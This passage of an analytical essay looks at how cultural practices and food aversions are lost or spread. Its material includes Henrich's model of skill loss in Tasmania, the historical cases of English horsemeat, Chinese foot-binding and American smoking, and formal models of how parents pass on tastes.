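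For Tasmania, Henrich starts from Jones's estimate of 4,000 people at the time of contact, living in 80 bands of about 50. If half were adults, and men and women learned different crafts, about 1,000 people could learn any one craft. If a fifth of those were too old to learn a new one, 800 remain. Before the sea rose, the Tasmanians could also learn from people on the mainland, so the number would have been higher, say 4,000. The table shows what happens to a hard craft, with α/β = 8, and an easier one, with α/β = 6. These ratios are illustrative, since nobody has measured α or β for any Tasmanian craft.

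| | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard craft (α/β = 8) | about 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.74β |
| Easier craft (α/β = 6) | about 230 | +2.87β | +1.26β |

So the same fall in population can ruin one craft while another keeps improving. This fits the archaeological evidence that Tasmanian stone tools became smaller and finer over the period in which bone tools disappeared. Random cultural drift explains this less well because, as Henrich points out, it has no particular tendency to remove the hardest crafts and can't account for steady improvement in the others.

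He also finds some support elsewhere. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, the Tasmanians and the Tiwi tied for the simplest food-getting equipment. The Tiwi were about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. The Fuegians, who had better equipment, were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in touch with their neighbours to the north.

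### Objections to the model

In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the philosopher Krist Vaesen objected that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill is distributed among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy. He reran it with milder assumptions and concluded that it largely held up, with some qualifications. But in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), he and three archaeologists argued that this model and a later one based on it link population to culture only under implausible conditions, and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological and ethnographic evidence.

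Much depends on the assumptions, such as the shape of the curve. With Henrich's curve, going from 4,000 learners to 800 reduces the best learner's lead over the average by about 1.3 standard deviations (a common measure of spread). With an ordinary bell curve, whose tails are thinner, it reduces the lead by only about 0.4, so isolation would do roughly a third as much damage.

The assumption that everyone can find and copy the best craftsman on the island matters even more. A band of 50 people had perhaps a dozen grown men. If men learned only within their own band, *N* would be 12, and any craft with α/β above about 3 would decay. Such a craft would also have decayed before the sea rose, so isolation would not explain the loss. Henrich argues that Tasmanians were well connected, because European practices spread quickly among them after contact. That is reasonable evidence about the nineteenth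 century, but weaker evidence about conditions five thousand years earlier.

The timing is also a problem for the model. Fish bones began to dwindle about 5,000 years, or some 200 generations, after the island was cut off. If the hard craft in the table lost 0.74β per generation, the total loss would be about 148β. The best of 4,000 learners is only about 8β better than the average one, so fishing skill would have had to fall by some eighteen times that gap before anyone ate noticeably less fish. The decline would be far slower if the number of learners was only just below the threshold, and Henrich says his analysis doesn't depend on the exact figure. But because the model can fit either a quick loss or a very slow one, the date of the loss gives it little support.

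### Losing a skill and losing a taste

Even if the model is right about bone tools and boats, it explains only why people might become unable to catch fish. The variable *z* measures how well they do something, and nothing in the equation represents whether they like the result. Someone who has forgotten how to bake can still enjoy cake. Similarly, Tasmanians who had merely forgotten how to fish should have been glad to eat fish that Europeans caught.

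Henrich writes that if the Tasmanians gave up fish because it wasn't worth the effort, this has to hold for every kind of fish, in every season, by every method. His own explanation, that they lost the skill, also has to cover every method. But the tide leaves small fish in rock pools, where a child can grab them, and women who could dive for crustaceans could surely have caught them too. The loss of traps and spears might explain why people ate much less fish, but it is harder to see how it would stop them from eating any.

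So the taste for fish must have changed as well as the skill of catching it, and either could have changed first. Perhaps the skill declined first, so catches shrank, fewer children grew up eating fish, and people who hardly knew it as food came to find it revolting. Or perhaps the taste changed first, say after a bad poisoning, and people stopped making traps because they no longer wanted fish. The archaeology doesn't help much, because traps made of wood or basketry usually rot, so nobody can check whether people stopped making them before or after they stopped eating fish.

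Whichever went first, each loss would then have helped to preserve the other. People who couldn't catch fish had few chances to discover they liked it, and if they found it disgusting, they had no reason to learn to catch it. This might explain why fishing never came back, which Henrich considers perhaps the most interesting part of the story. The Tasmanians lived beside waters full of fish for nearly four thousand years, and someone must occasionally have had the chance to try one. If lack of skill had been the only obstacle, we would expect at least one group to have reinvented some simple way of fishing. An aversion or a taboo would have discouraged them from trying.

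### Why the case can't date the disgust

We can't use Tasmania to estimate how long a population takes to become disgusted by something it once ate. The last fish bones are about 3,800 years old, and the first reports of disgust date from the eighteenth century. At twenty-five years to a generation, that gap spans roughly 150 generations, and there is no evidence of what people in any of them thought about fish.

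The disgust could be older than the last bones, if it was why people stopped eating fish. It could also have developed among the grandchildren of the last people to eat fish, as in the snail village, or two thousand years later. It could have faded and come back, or arisen separately in different parts of the island. Any of these histories would leave the same middens and the same reports. Three generations might have been enough for the disgust to develop, and that is only 2 per cent of the time between the last bones and the reports.

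## How many generations it takes: horsemeat, foot-binding and smoking

A common idea is that once people drop a practice, it comes to seem strange or disgusting within a few generations. To test this, we need to know when the practice fell out of use and when people began to condemn it or find it disgusting. In Tasmania these dates are too far apart to help. We have better dates for English horsemeat, Chinese foot-binding and American smoking. If a generation is twenty-five years, the gaps in these cases are short, but the events happened in a different order than in the snail village.

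### Horsemeat

In early 2013, British shoppers learned that some of their supermarket beef was horse. Many were revolted, although people across the Channel eat horse. In *Horses for Courses?* (2013), the archaeologist Kristopher Poole examined the origins of the English aversion by comparing what churchmen wrote about eating horse with the horse bones from Anglo-Saxon settlements. His comparison begins in the late sixth century, when missionaries started to convert the English.

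Before and during the conversion, some people ate horse, perhaps mostly at feasts. *Why did the English people stop eating horses in the Middle Ages?* (2013), a summary of Poole's findings, describes settlements with horses' heads but without the bones that carry most of the meat. People may have butchered the animals there and shared out the joints to eat elsewhere. A few graves hold only a horse's head, possibly the remains of a funeral meal. By the middle of the Anglo-Saxon period, most sites with butchered horse bones belonged to poorer people. Poole suggests that the poor ate horse out of necessity during famines, or that they kept up pagan customs for longer than richer people did. According to Archaeology's *Why Brits Stopped Eating Horsemeat* (2013), the habit gradually died out from the end of the eighth century onwards.

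The Anglo-Saxons, however, ate little horse even before the Church prohibited it. domain-b's *Anglo-Saxon England went off horse meat* (2013) reports that most people had access to horses but rarely ate them. A late seventh-century handbook of penances linked to Theodore, Archbishop of Canterbury, doesn't forbid eating horse but says it is not customary. In about 732 Pope Gregory III told Boniface, an English missionary in Germany, to suppress horse-eating, which he called filthy. In 786 papal legates in England complained that many people there still ate horse.

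Poole thinks church leaders objected mainly because they associated horsemeat with pagan worship. Some of their other food rules look more like hygiene measures. A University of Nottingham (2013) blog post on Anglo-Saxon food mentions handbooks that forbade eating anything carrion birds or vermin had touched.

So most people were already avoiding horse when the church condemned it, and the remaining eaters gave it up around the time of the legates' visit or soon after. The end of the eighth century was about four generations after Theodore's handbook and about eight after the first missionaries. These dates are for the taboo, though, and don't establish when people came to find horsemeat disgusting. The word "filthy" comes from a pope's letter about Germans, and no Anglo-Saxon villager recorded how he felt about horsemeat. The poor may have given it up with regret, like the old woman who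 missed her snails.

Whenever the aversion began, it outlasted its original reason, since few shoppers in 2013 were worried about pagan worship. In 1868 enthusiasts held a banquet at the Langham Hotel in London to promote horsemeat as cheap and wholesome, but the English public continued to avoid it. Many Britons did eat horse during and after the Second World War, when the government rationed beef but not horsemeat, but the habit faded once beef was plentiful again.

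The medieval church had condemned horsemeat in France too, but the government legalised horse butchers in 1866 and the trade flourished. Turchin could eat his horsemeat sandwich in Paris because the French had dropped the taboo.

### Foot-binding

A Chinese mother who bound her daughter's feet bent the four smaller toes under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night until it set into a bowed, pointed shape about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) puts the usual starting age at six to eight and cites an estimate that one girl in ten died as a result. The practice began at court around the tenth or eleventh century and spread to lower social classes. By 1835, between half and four fifths of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place.

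People condemned foot-binding long before they gave it up. The Manchu rulers, whose own people didn't bind feet, tried to abolish it in the 1660s and failed. Influential scholars attacked it throughout the nineteenth century with no visible effect. Missionaries founded the first society against it in 1874, Chinese reformers founded a much larger one in 1897, and the new republic banned it in 1912. The practice collapsed about ten generations after the Manchus tried to abolish it.

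Foot-binding collapsed very quickly. The best-known figures come from Tinghsien, a conservative rural district 125 miles south of Peking, where the sociologist Sidney Gamble studied a sample of more than 500 families in 1929. Mackie reports that 99 per cent of the women had bound feet in 1889, 94 per cent in 1899 and none in 1919. These are probably years of birth, because the World History Encyclopedia says that binding was almost universal among women over forty in the 1929 sample, and those women were born before 1889. Girls born in 1899 reached the usual age for binding in about 1906, and those born in 1919 in about 1926. Tinghsien therefore went from binding nearly every girl to binding none in about twenty years, which is less than one family generation, so in some families the eldest daughter must have had bound feet and the youngest natural ones.

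In other places, foot-binding declined more slowly or began to decline later. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) uses interviews with more than 7,600 elderly women from twelve inland provinces. Of those born before 1943, 57 per cent had had their feet bound at some time, compared with 90 per cent of the mothers they reported on. In most of these regions the decline took about a generation and a half. It began among girls born in the first years of the twentieth century and was nearly complete among those born in the early 1940s.

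In the 1990s Californian researchers examined 193 women in Beijing. The Museum of the City of San Francisco reports that they found bound-foot deformities in 38 per cent of women aged eighty or over and 18 per cent of women in their seventies. The women in their seventies were born in the 1910s and 1920s. Some of those with deformities may have been the same age as the last girls bound in Tinghsien, and others may have moved to Beijing from places where binding went on longer. In the village of Liuyi it continued until about 1957, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In China, foot binding slowly slips into history* (2012). A woman there recalled that she started binding her feet at seven, in 1943, because every girl her age did.

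Foot-binding became shameful while millions of women still had bound feet. TRC Leiden's *Chinese Lotus Shoes* describes husbands who abandoned their wives to look modern, and students who would marry only educated women with natural feet. People sometimes ridiculed women with bound feet in public. A mother might break her daughter's toes to make her marriageable, and by the time the daughter was twenty, modern men might refuse to marry her because of her bound feet.

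### Why families stopped together

Mackie argues that foot-binding survived centuries of disapproval and then vanished in one generation because it was a convention, like driving on the left. Drivers who think the right is better still keep left because everyone else does. Likewise, parents who hated foot-binding bound their daughters' feet if they expected other parents to refuse a bride with natural feet.

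The model is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose 100 families marry among themselves, and *n* of them leave their daughters' feet natural. Let the value of each choice to a family be

binding = 0.05*n*, and natural feet = 0.1*n* − 3.

The numbers are only an illustration, but the pattern comes from Mackie. Natural feet become a better choice as more families accept them. Binding also becomes a slightly better choice, because a daughter with bound feet stands out more when fewer girls have them.

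If everyone binds, *n* is 0, so binding is worth 0, natural feet are worth −3, and no family will stop alone. If 30 families stop together, natural feet are worth 0 to them, so they are no worse off than when everyone was binding, and a larger group would be better off. But binding is then worth 1.5, so each family is tempted to bind its own daughter while the others stop. This is why the anti-binding societies asked for public pledges, which a family could not break without losing face. Parents promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so every family that joined also provided husbands for the other families' daughters.

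When 60 families have stopped, stopping and continuing are each worth 3 to a family. Beyond that tipping point, every remaining family does better if it stops, so none needs a pledge to stop.

Education lowers the tipping point. Suppose reformers teach people that binding causes disease and that the rest of the world manages without it, and this adds 1 to the value of natural feet and takes 1 from the value of binding. The two choices are then equal in value when 20 families have stopped. The 30 who pledged are more than enough, so the other 70 stop too.

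Mackie thought female genital cutting in Africa was also a convention of the marriage market, and argued that the same approach could end it. He later learned that villages in Senegal had devised a similar pledge without having heard of his article. This suggests that people who follow such a convention can see for themselves why it's hard for anyone to abandon it alone, though it is weaker evidence about what happened in China.

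### The price of yarn

*Bound Feet, Young Hands*, by the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, explains the end of foot-binding through the work girls did. Bossen and Gates quote an eighty-year-old woman from Shaanxi province whose mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven. Her mother told her nobody would want her with big feet, then made her walk home, sit down and spin. She spun for her own household and for neighbours, who paid her in money or steamed bread.

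Foot-binding may have helped parents keep young daughters at dull but useful work, because a girl whose feet hurt will stay at her spinning wheel. Once factories could make yarn more cheaply, the work lost its value. In some markets raw cotton came to cost more than the thread a girl could spin from it. Railways and roads brought factory goods to some counties decades before others, which would explain why binding ended at such different times.

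Interviews with rural women also give reason to doubt that the campaigns were the main cause of foot-binding's decline in the countryside. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips found that women who had heard of a ban as girls were just as likely to have had their feet bound as women who had not heard of one. Some families unbound a girl's feet to avoid a fine, then bound them again after the inspector left. Mackie acknowledges that hardly any of the women Gates interviewed remembered hearing anti-binding propaganda, but he thinks the campaigns may have reached villages indirectly, through the example of the elite.

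Melissa Brown, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, also doubts that girls needed bound feet to marry. She told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that 99 per cent of the women in her survey found husbands, though only about a third still had bound feet when they married. Binding was linked to marrying into a richer family in only two of the 28 counties she had studied earlier.

This is less damaging to Mackie's account than it seems. Most of these women married when binding was already in decline, and by then, on his account, natural feet would no longer have put many families off. China also had more men than women, so almost any woman could find a husband. The women's continued belief that binding helped a girl to marry is a bigger problem for him, because in his model families stop binding when they no longer expect it to affect marriage.

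The handwork account has problems of its own. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022) compares two analyses of largely the same interviews. Bossen and Gates found that paid handwork multiplied the odds that a girl had bound feet by 2.1, but they didn't control for differences such as family wealth. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips did, and found that girls who did such work were only 1.24 times as likely as other girls to have bound feet. For Sichuan province their figure was 1.05, compared with Bossen and Gates's 2.5.

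If the 2.5 is also a ratio of odds, that may explain part of this gap. Suppose 90 per cent of girls without paid work had bound feet, which is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 2.5 gives odds of 22.5 to 1, or about 96 per cent, which is only 1.07 times 90. A ratio of odds and a ratio of percentages would differ less where binding was less common, so this probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Girls with bound feet also spun no more yarn per day than other girls, though they should have spun more if binding kept them at the wheel.

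rosehadshar concludes that the campaigns brought the end forward in the cities, perhaps by decades, while economic change would have finished foot-binding in the countryside anyway. That seems about right. There is some evidence from Taiwan that campaigns could work. According to *What led to the demise of foot binding?*, Japanese officials and local elites campaigned against binding there from 1895, and within ten years they had discouraged many parents from starting it, though women whose feet were already bound did not unbind them.

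Cheap yarn explains why a mother might stop binding her daughter's feet, but not why she would be ashamed of her own. That shame probably came from reformers and the city people who had adopted their views.

### Smoking

Smoking became objectionable while many people still smoked. According to Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue*, Americans thought cigarettes stylish and sophisticated through the 1950s, when film stars and doctors endorsed them. By the 1990s, many thought smoking disgusting, inconsiderate and wrong.

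The US government's first major report on smoking and health came out in January 1964, when the country had about 70 million regular smokers. It found that men who smoked died of lung cancer at roughly ten times the rate of men who didn't. In federal surveys, the share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 25 per cent in 1990, and was below 12 per cent by 2022.

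So a quarter of adults still smoked when many of the rest already found the habit disgusting. The change took about forty years, or a little over one and a half generations. Someone who was thirty in 1955 could have offered guests cigarettes out of politeness and, at seventy, sent a grandson out to the porch to smoke. Unfamiliarity can't explain the change, because in 1990 nearly everyone knew what a smoky room was like, and many who complained about it had once smoked themselves.

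Psychologists call this process moralization. *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* defines it as the gradual movement of an activity from morally neutral to morally contemptible, which in this report's terms turns a preference into a value. An article from Psychology in Action reports a series of studies in which the belief that a health behaviour causes harm was a powerful reason for people to moralize it. Later evidence that smoking also harms others must have helped to moralize it, because filling a nursery with smoke is wrong in a way that damaging only one's own lungs, which may just seem foolish, is not.

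Evidence of harm isn't enough by itself to turn a society against smoking. Tobacco is no safer in Denmark than in the United States, but *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?*, which compared smokers in the two countries, describes Denmark as lenient towards smoking.

American smokers had also become poorer and less educated than other Americans. By the early 2000s, 28 per cent of people who had not finished high school smoked, compared with 13 per cent of those with a college degree. People may find it easier to look down on a habit when they already look down on those who have it. But educated people may simply have quit sooner, so we can't tell from these figures how much that prejudice mattered.

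### Speed and order

| | Horsemeat in England | Foot-binding in China | Smoking in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Church opposition to pagan customs | Reform campaigns in cities, cheap factory yarn in the countryside | Evidence of harm to smokers, then to others |
| Order of events | Few people ate it, the church condemned it, and the rest stopped | Critics condemned it for centuries, then use collapsed as shame spread | Condemnation grew while a quarter of adults still smoked |
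| Speed | About four generations for the remaining eaters to stop | Less than one generation in Tinghsien, about one and a half across inland regions | About one and a half generations from stylish to disgusting |
| Who enforced it | Clergy, through penances | Pledge societies, parents of sons, officials with fines | Non-smokers, employers and governments |
| Did it reverse? | Briefly in wartime England, lastingly in France | No | No, although nicotine has come back in e-cigarettes |

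Foot-binding and smoking went from respectable to shameful within a single lifetime, so "within a few generations" is a cautious estimate for both. The estimate may be right for horsemeat, but only if the prohibitions reflect what ordinary people felt.

The usual story is less accurate about the order. In that story, people drop a practice, forget it and then recoil from it, as the snail-eaters' grandchildren did. But people condemned foot-binding in China and smoking in the United States while both were still common, and the condemnation helped to end them. In England, horsemeat had fallen out of general use before the ban, but the people the church was trying to stop hadn't forgotten it, because they were still eating it.

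These changes could be so quick because older people could change their minds, and nobody had to wait for them to die. A reformer could persuade a woman of forty that she had been wrong to bind her eldest daughter's feet, in time to spare the youngest. Forgetting a practice takes longer, because it requires children who have never seen it and perhaps grandchildren who have never heard anyone praise it.

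### The practices nobody remembers

We remember horsemeat, foot-binding and smoking because people came to feel strongly about them, so these three cases are poor evidence that condemnation usually comes first or that abandoned practices usually become repellent.

Suppose a society drops 100 practices over two centuries, and 10 of them become disgusting to later generations while the other 90 merely go out of date. Historians and novelists remember 8 of the disgusting ones, because they make good stories, but only 5 of the rest. Of the 13 practices that anyone can name, 62 per cent became disgusting, compared with 10 per cent of all the practices the society dropped.

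Practices that somebody campaigned against are also overrepresented in the surviving records, because campaigners leave dated pamphlets, membership lists and laws. As rosehadshar points out, much of the evidence that campaigns ended foot-binding comes from the anti-binding societies' own records. If a village stopped eating snails and its grandchildren gradually came to loathe them, nobody would have written down when the loathing began. Aversions that develop only after a practice ends could therefore be common and still be missing from any set of well-dated cases.

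Failed campaigns are also easy to overlook. More than a dozen American states banned the sale of cigarettes between the 1890s and the early 1920s, partly on moral grounds, but all of them had repealed their bans by the end of 1927. Americans then smoked more than ever for thirty years, which makes those laws a poor starting point for counting how many generations the change took.

rosehadshar raises a related doubt about whether foot-binding is typical even of practices that people came to think wrong. Many societies with similar economies never bound feet, so it may have been easier to give up than a practice such as slavery, which appeared in many parts of the world and often made money for the people who kept it going.

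A fairer test would start with a list made before anyone knew which preferences would change, such as the dishes in an eighteenth-century cookery book. Researchers could find out when people stopped cooking each dish and ask people today whether they would eat it. Some dishes, such as calf's head, would probably disgust many of them, while others might just seem like a lot of work.

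## How an aversion spreads through a population

An aversion can spread without anything like the campaigns and cheap factory yarn that helped to end foot-binding, because children take after some adults more than others. Suppose a tenth of the villagers can't stand snails and the rest eat them. Whether the share who dislike them grows or shrinks depends on how often parents of each kind pass on their taste, and on whom the children who don't acquire it copy instead. Bisin and Verdier (2001) modeled this process in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, and economists are still extending their model.

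### Copying a parent or someone else

Each adult in the model has one child and either avoids snails or eats them. Children start with no taste for or against snails and are exposed to their parent's taste first. An avoiding parent passes on the aversion with probability *d*₁, and a snail-eating parent passes on the liking with probability *d*₂. If the parent fails to pass on their taste, the child copies a random adult from the village, who is an avoider with probability *q*, the share of avoiders.

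An avoider's child can therefore become an avoider in two ways, by taking after the parent or by copying some other avoider. The chance of one or the other is *d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*q*. An eater's child becomes an avoider only if the parent fails and the child then copies an avoider, which has a chance of (1 − *d*₂)*q*. Since avoiders make up a share *q* of the parents and eaters make up 1 − *q*, the share of avoiders among the children is

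*q*[*d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*q*] + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*₂)*q*.

Multiplying this out and subtracting the old share *q* gives the change in one generation:

change in *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Avoiders become more common if they pass on their aversion to their children at a higher rate than eaters pass on their eating habit. Copying random adults doesn't favour either side, because when the two rates are equal, it moves as many children one way as the other. Change is fastest when the village is evenly split, because few parents pass on the aversion when avoiders are rare, and few children are left to convert when eaters are rare.

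Suppose avoiding parents succeed in passing on their preference 60 per cent of the time and eating parents 20 per cent. If avoiders start at 10 per cent of the village, their share grows by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 3.6 percentage points, in the first generation. It then rises to 18, 24, 32 and 40 per cent, and reaches about half in the sixth generation, or after 150 years if a generation lasts twenty-five. By the eleventh generation it is 90 per cent.

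Parents who avoid snails could pass on their aversion more reliably than snail eaters pass on their liking, even if they are no better at teaching. Their children may never taste snails and so can't discover that they like them, while a snail eater's child can be put off by one bad plate.

### How hard parents try

In the full model, parents decide how much effort to put into passing on their taste. Bisin and Verdier assume that parents have imperfect empathy, meaning that they judge what their child eats by their own taste. A mother who loathes snails minds her son eating them, even if she correctly foresees that he will enjoy them. Every parent in the model therefore wants a child with the same taste. Let *V*₁ be how much an avoider minds having a child who eats snails, and *V*₂ how much an eater minds having a child who won't.

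*Agents with imperfect empathy may survive natural selection* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) offers an explanation of how evolution could produce parents like this, when those who gave their children whatever taste suited the times would seem likely to leave more descendants. Suppose a person whose taste suits current conditions has three children, and a person whose taste doesn't has two. Changing a child's taste means 0.8 fewer children on average, perhaps because learning a new taste takes time. If conditions reverse in every generation, a family that always adapts has 2.2 children per person, which makes 4.84 grandchildren. A family that never adapts has 3 × 2 = 6 grandchildren.

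With these numbers, the stubborn families win only if conditions reverse in more than about 65 per cent of generations, and the threshold is at least half whatever numbers are chosen. Few foods are likely to have switched between wholesome and harmful that often. Imperfect empathy could survive natural selection in this way, but this probably isn't why human parents have it.

Effort costs parents time and patience. Suppose a success rate of *d* costs *d*²/2, so that each further improvement is dearer than the last. Effort makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have picked up the other taste. For an avoider's child that chance is 1 − *q*, so a small improvement in the success rate is worth (1 − *q*)*V*₁ to the parent for each unit of improvement. Its cost is *d*₁ for each unit. The parent does best where the two are equal, and the same reasoning applies to eaters, so

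*d*₁ = (1 − *q*)*V*₁ and *d*₂ = *qV*₂.

Parents in a small minority therefore try hard, while parents in a large majority leave most of the work to the neighbours. As avoiders become more common, their effort falls and the eaters' effort rises. The share stops changing when the two success rates are equal, which happens at

*q* = *V*₁/(*V*₁ + *V*₂).

If *V*₁ is 0.6 and *V*₂ is 0.2, avoiders settle at 75 per cent of the population. The table compares this with the earlier example, in which the success rates themselves were fixed at 0.6 and 0.2.

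| Generation | Avoiders, with fixed success rates | Avoiders, when parents choose their effort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 24% | 28% |
| 6 | 50% | 49% |
| 9 | 78% | 62% |
| 12 | 94% | 68% |
| Eventually | 100% | 75% |

The aversion spreads faster at first when parents choose how much effort to make. Nine villagers in ten eat snails at the start, so eaters assume their children will too and make little effort to encourage them, succeeding only 2 per cent of the time. By the time they notice that fewer people are eating snails and try harder, avoiders are a majority. Their effort is still enough to keep a quarter of the village eating snails.

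At that point both kinds of parent succeed only 15 per cent of the time. In each generation, about 16 per cent of all children are eaters born to avoiders, and another 16 per cent are avoiders born to eaters. The correlation between parents and children would be 0.15, well within the range of 0 to 0.3 that psychologists usually find for food preferences. The values of *V*₁ and *V*₂ are invented, so this match doesn't confirm the model, but the example shows that parents can make a real effort to pass on a taste and still have children whose tastes barely resemble theirs.

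### When one taste takes over

Both tastes survive only if both kinds of parent care whether their children share their taste. If *V*₂ is zero, eaters make no effort to pass on their taste, and avoiders eventually take over the whole village. If it is 0.02, avoiders settle at 97 per cent. An aversion may have an advantage over a liking, because people who find snails revolting often don't want to see anyone else eat them, whereas many people who enjoy snails wouldn't care if a child refused them.

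The result also requires that parents can make up for neighbours who disagree with them. Bisin and Verdier describe a variant, called "It takes a village to raise a child", in which they can't. Each child sees the parent and a random adult together, and the parent's effort works only if that adult shares the parent's taste. Otherwise the child copies a second random adult. Parents in a minority stop trying, because the first adult usually disagrees with them and their effort has little effect.

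If effort is as burdensome to parents as before, avoiding parents succeed at a rate of *q*²(1 − *q*)*V*₁, and eating parents at a rate of (1 − *q*)²*qV*₂. These rates are equal when *q* is *V*₂/(*V*₁ + *V*₂), or 25 per cent with the same values of 0.6 and 0.2. Avoiders take over if they start above 25 per cent and disappear if they start below it. The takeover would be extremely slow, since avoiders starting at 30 per cent would gain less than a fifth of a percentage point in the next generation. The earlier version produced a mixed village and this one produces a uniform one, though each group of parents minds exactly as much in both, so knowing how strongly people feel about snails isn't enough to predict the outcome.

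Family size can also decide the outcome. If both kinds of parent are equally good at passing on their taste and can't adjust their effort, the side with more children takes over. If parents can adjust their effort, both tastes survive, and larger families only increase a side's final share.

Tastes can also vary by degree. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) reviews models in which a child's taste is a weighted average of the parent's and the whole society's. Differences between families then shrink until everyone has much the same taste. The review also describes Wu and Zhang's 2022 model of political ideologies, which has two extreme groups and one moderate group. The model could also describe people who hate snails, people who love them and people who are indifferent. If the two extreme groups object to each other at least twice as much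 as they object to the moderates, the moderates eventually disappear, because parents in the extreme groups try harder to pass on their tastes.

### Disgust and sixteenth-century manners

Some rules may be easier to pass on than others, regardless of how hard parents try. The philosopher Shaun Nichols suggested that the difference depends on emotion. People remember things that arouse strong feelings better than neutral things, so they may be more likely to enforce a rule against a revolting act and teach it to their children.

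Nichols (2002), in *On the Genealogy of Norms*, tested this with sixteenth-century etiquette. He took rules from *On Good Manners for Boys*, a popular guide by the Dutch humanist Erasmus, and had two groups of independent coders classify them by whether the forbidden act provokes core disgust, the kind people feel at things such as mucus and vomit, and whether the rule is still part of good manners. Rules against disgusting acts were much more likely to have survived than other rules.

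But the coders were modern people who had grown up with the rules that survived. Perhaps the acts disgust us because our parents stopped us from doing them. In *Manners*, Wouters gives the example of Erasmus, who told his readers to spit under the table, not on it or over it. Later rules restricted spitting further and then banned it, and most Westerners no longer feel the urge to spit. A coder today would probably find any spitting at dinner disgusting, while Erasmus seems to have objected only to where people spat.

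Growing up with a rule may make people disgusted by the act it prohibits, which could produce Nichols's result even if disgust did nothing to preserve rules. Suppose a guide has 60 rules, none about anything that disgusted people at the time, and 30 survive by luck. People who grow up with the surviving rules come to be disgusted by 15 of the acts they prohibit. They also happen to be disgusted by 5 of the acts that the forgotten rules prohibited. Coders would then find 20 disgusting acts and report that 75 per cent of the rules against them survived, compared with 38 per cent of the other rules.

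How serious the objection is depends on how much disgust has changed. Norbert Elias traced modern standards of disgust and cleanliness to the courts of the Renaissance. If he was right, many of the coders' reactions are younger than the rules. According to First Things' *History of Disgust*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Elias looked at too short a period, and points out that Roman sanitation was in many respects better than Britain's until very recently. But evidence about sanitation doesn't show what Romans found disgusting at table.

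The objection is weaker for acts that involve vomit or faeces than for spitting, since people in very different societies find vomit and faeces revolting. But people may have kept the rules against these acts because the acts spread disease. A better test would classify the rules by what sixteenth-century writers called disgusting. Until someone does that, Nichols's study is good evidence that rules against disgusting acts are more likely to survive, but only moderate evidence that they survive because of disgust.

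### What a weak preference can do

Even a slight advantage can decide the outcome if it always works in the same direction. Acerbi and de Courson (2025), in *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture*, modelled populations in which people copy one another but also have a preference of their own. They use "preference" only for an inclination that doesn't come from other people and doesn't change, such as an inborn liking for a flavour, so a disgust that a child learned from her grandmother wouldn't count.

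They looked at two kinds of copying, conformity and prestige, and at two kinds of trait. A trait can be an either/or choice, such as whether to eat snails, or a matter of degree, such as how many to eat in a month. In three of the four combinations, the population ends up with what individuals prefer, however weak that preference is.

Conformity on an either/or choice is the exception. Suppose nearly everyone in the village avoids snails, although people would like them if they tried them. In each round, every villager looks at three others and does what most of them do. In addition, a fraction *s* of the avoiders try snails of their own accord and take to them. If *p* is the share of eaters, it changes in each round by

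*p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) + *s*(1 − *p*).

The first term, conformity, is negative while eaters are a minority, so it pushes their share back towards zero. The second term, individual preference, always pushes it upwards. The two cancel when 2*p*² − *p* + *s* = 0, which has solutions only if *s* is at most 1/8. If *s* is 0.10, the share of eaters rises from zero to about 14 per cent and stays there, unless chance lifts it above 36 per cent, after which snail eating spreads to the rest of the village. If *s* is above 1/8, the share keeps rising until everyone eats snails.

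A small change in preference can therefore have sudden effects. If snails slowly became more appealing, perhaps because of a better recipe, little would happen until *s* passed 1/8, and then the aversion would collapse. Acerbi and de Courson offer this as a simple explanation of cultural tipping points. The threshold of 1/8 assumes that people conform fully and that each has three people to copy. It is lower if people conform less and higher if they look at more people.

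When the trait varies by degree, conformity no longer protects the majority. Villagers move towards the average of the people they observe, which brings them closer together but leaves the village average where it was. Only the individual preference moves that average, so it determines where the average ends up. This result follows almost directly from treating conformity as averaging, and the researchers say other ways of modelling it need testing.

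It could also take a long time. If the preference moves 1 per cent of the remaining distance in each round, the village needs 69 rounds to get halfway. That is about ten weeks if a round is a daily dinner, and more than 1,700 years if it is a generation.

Copying a few admired people, who are no more likely than anyone else to eat snails, doesn't protect the villagers' aversion. If the trait is a matter of degree, the average again drifts towards the preference. If people either eat snails or don't, the share of eaters changes at random, with a slight upward tendency. It may fall to zero, but it rises again when some people try snails. Once it reaches 100 per cent it stays there, because people in the model give up snails only by copying an avoider, and none are left.

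With stronger prestige, villagers copy fewer people, so the share of eaters swings more widely and reaches 100 per cent sooner. But real villagers sometimes give up a food on their own, for instance after a bad meal. If villagers in the model did the same, the share would not stay at 100 per cent permanently.

These results make it harder to explain arbitrary aversions, meaning aversions to things most people would like if they grew up with them. Conformity can preserve such an aversion if the choice is all-or-nothing and people aren't strongly drawn to what they avoid. A complete ban on snails should therefore last longer than a custom of eating only a few. If either condition fails, the aversion should eventually disappear because people like the food.

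An aversion needs much less support to spread if it matches a tendency many people already have. Even if animal foods disgust people only slightly more than plants do, people copying one another could turn that difference into a strong worldwide pattern of meat taboos. Finding the same aversion in many societies therefore doesn't show that people are born with a strong dislike.

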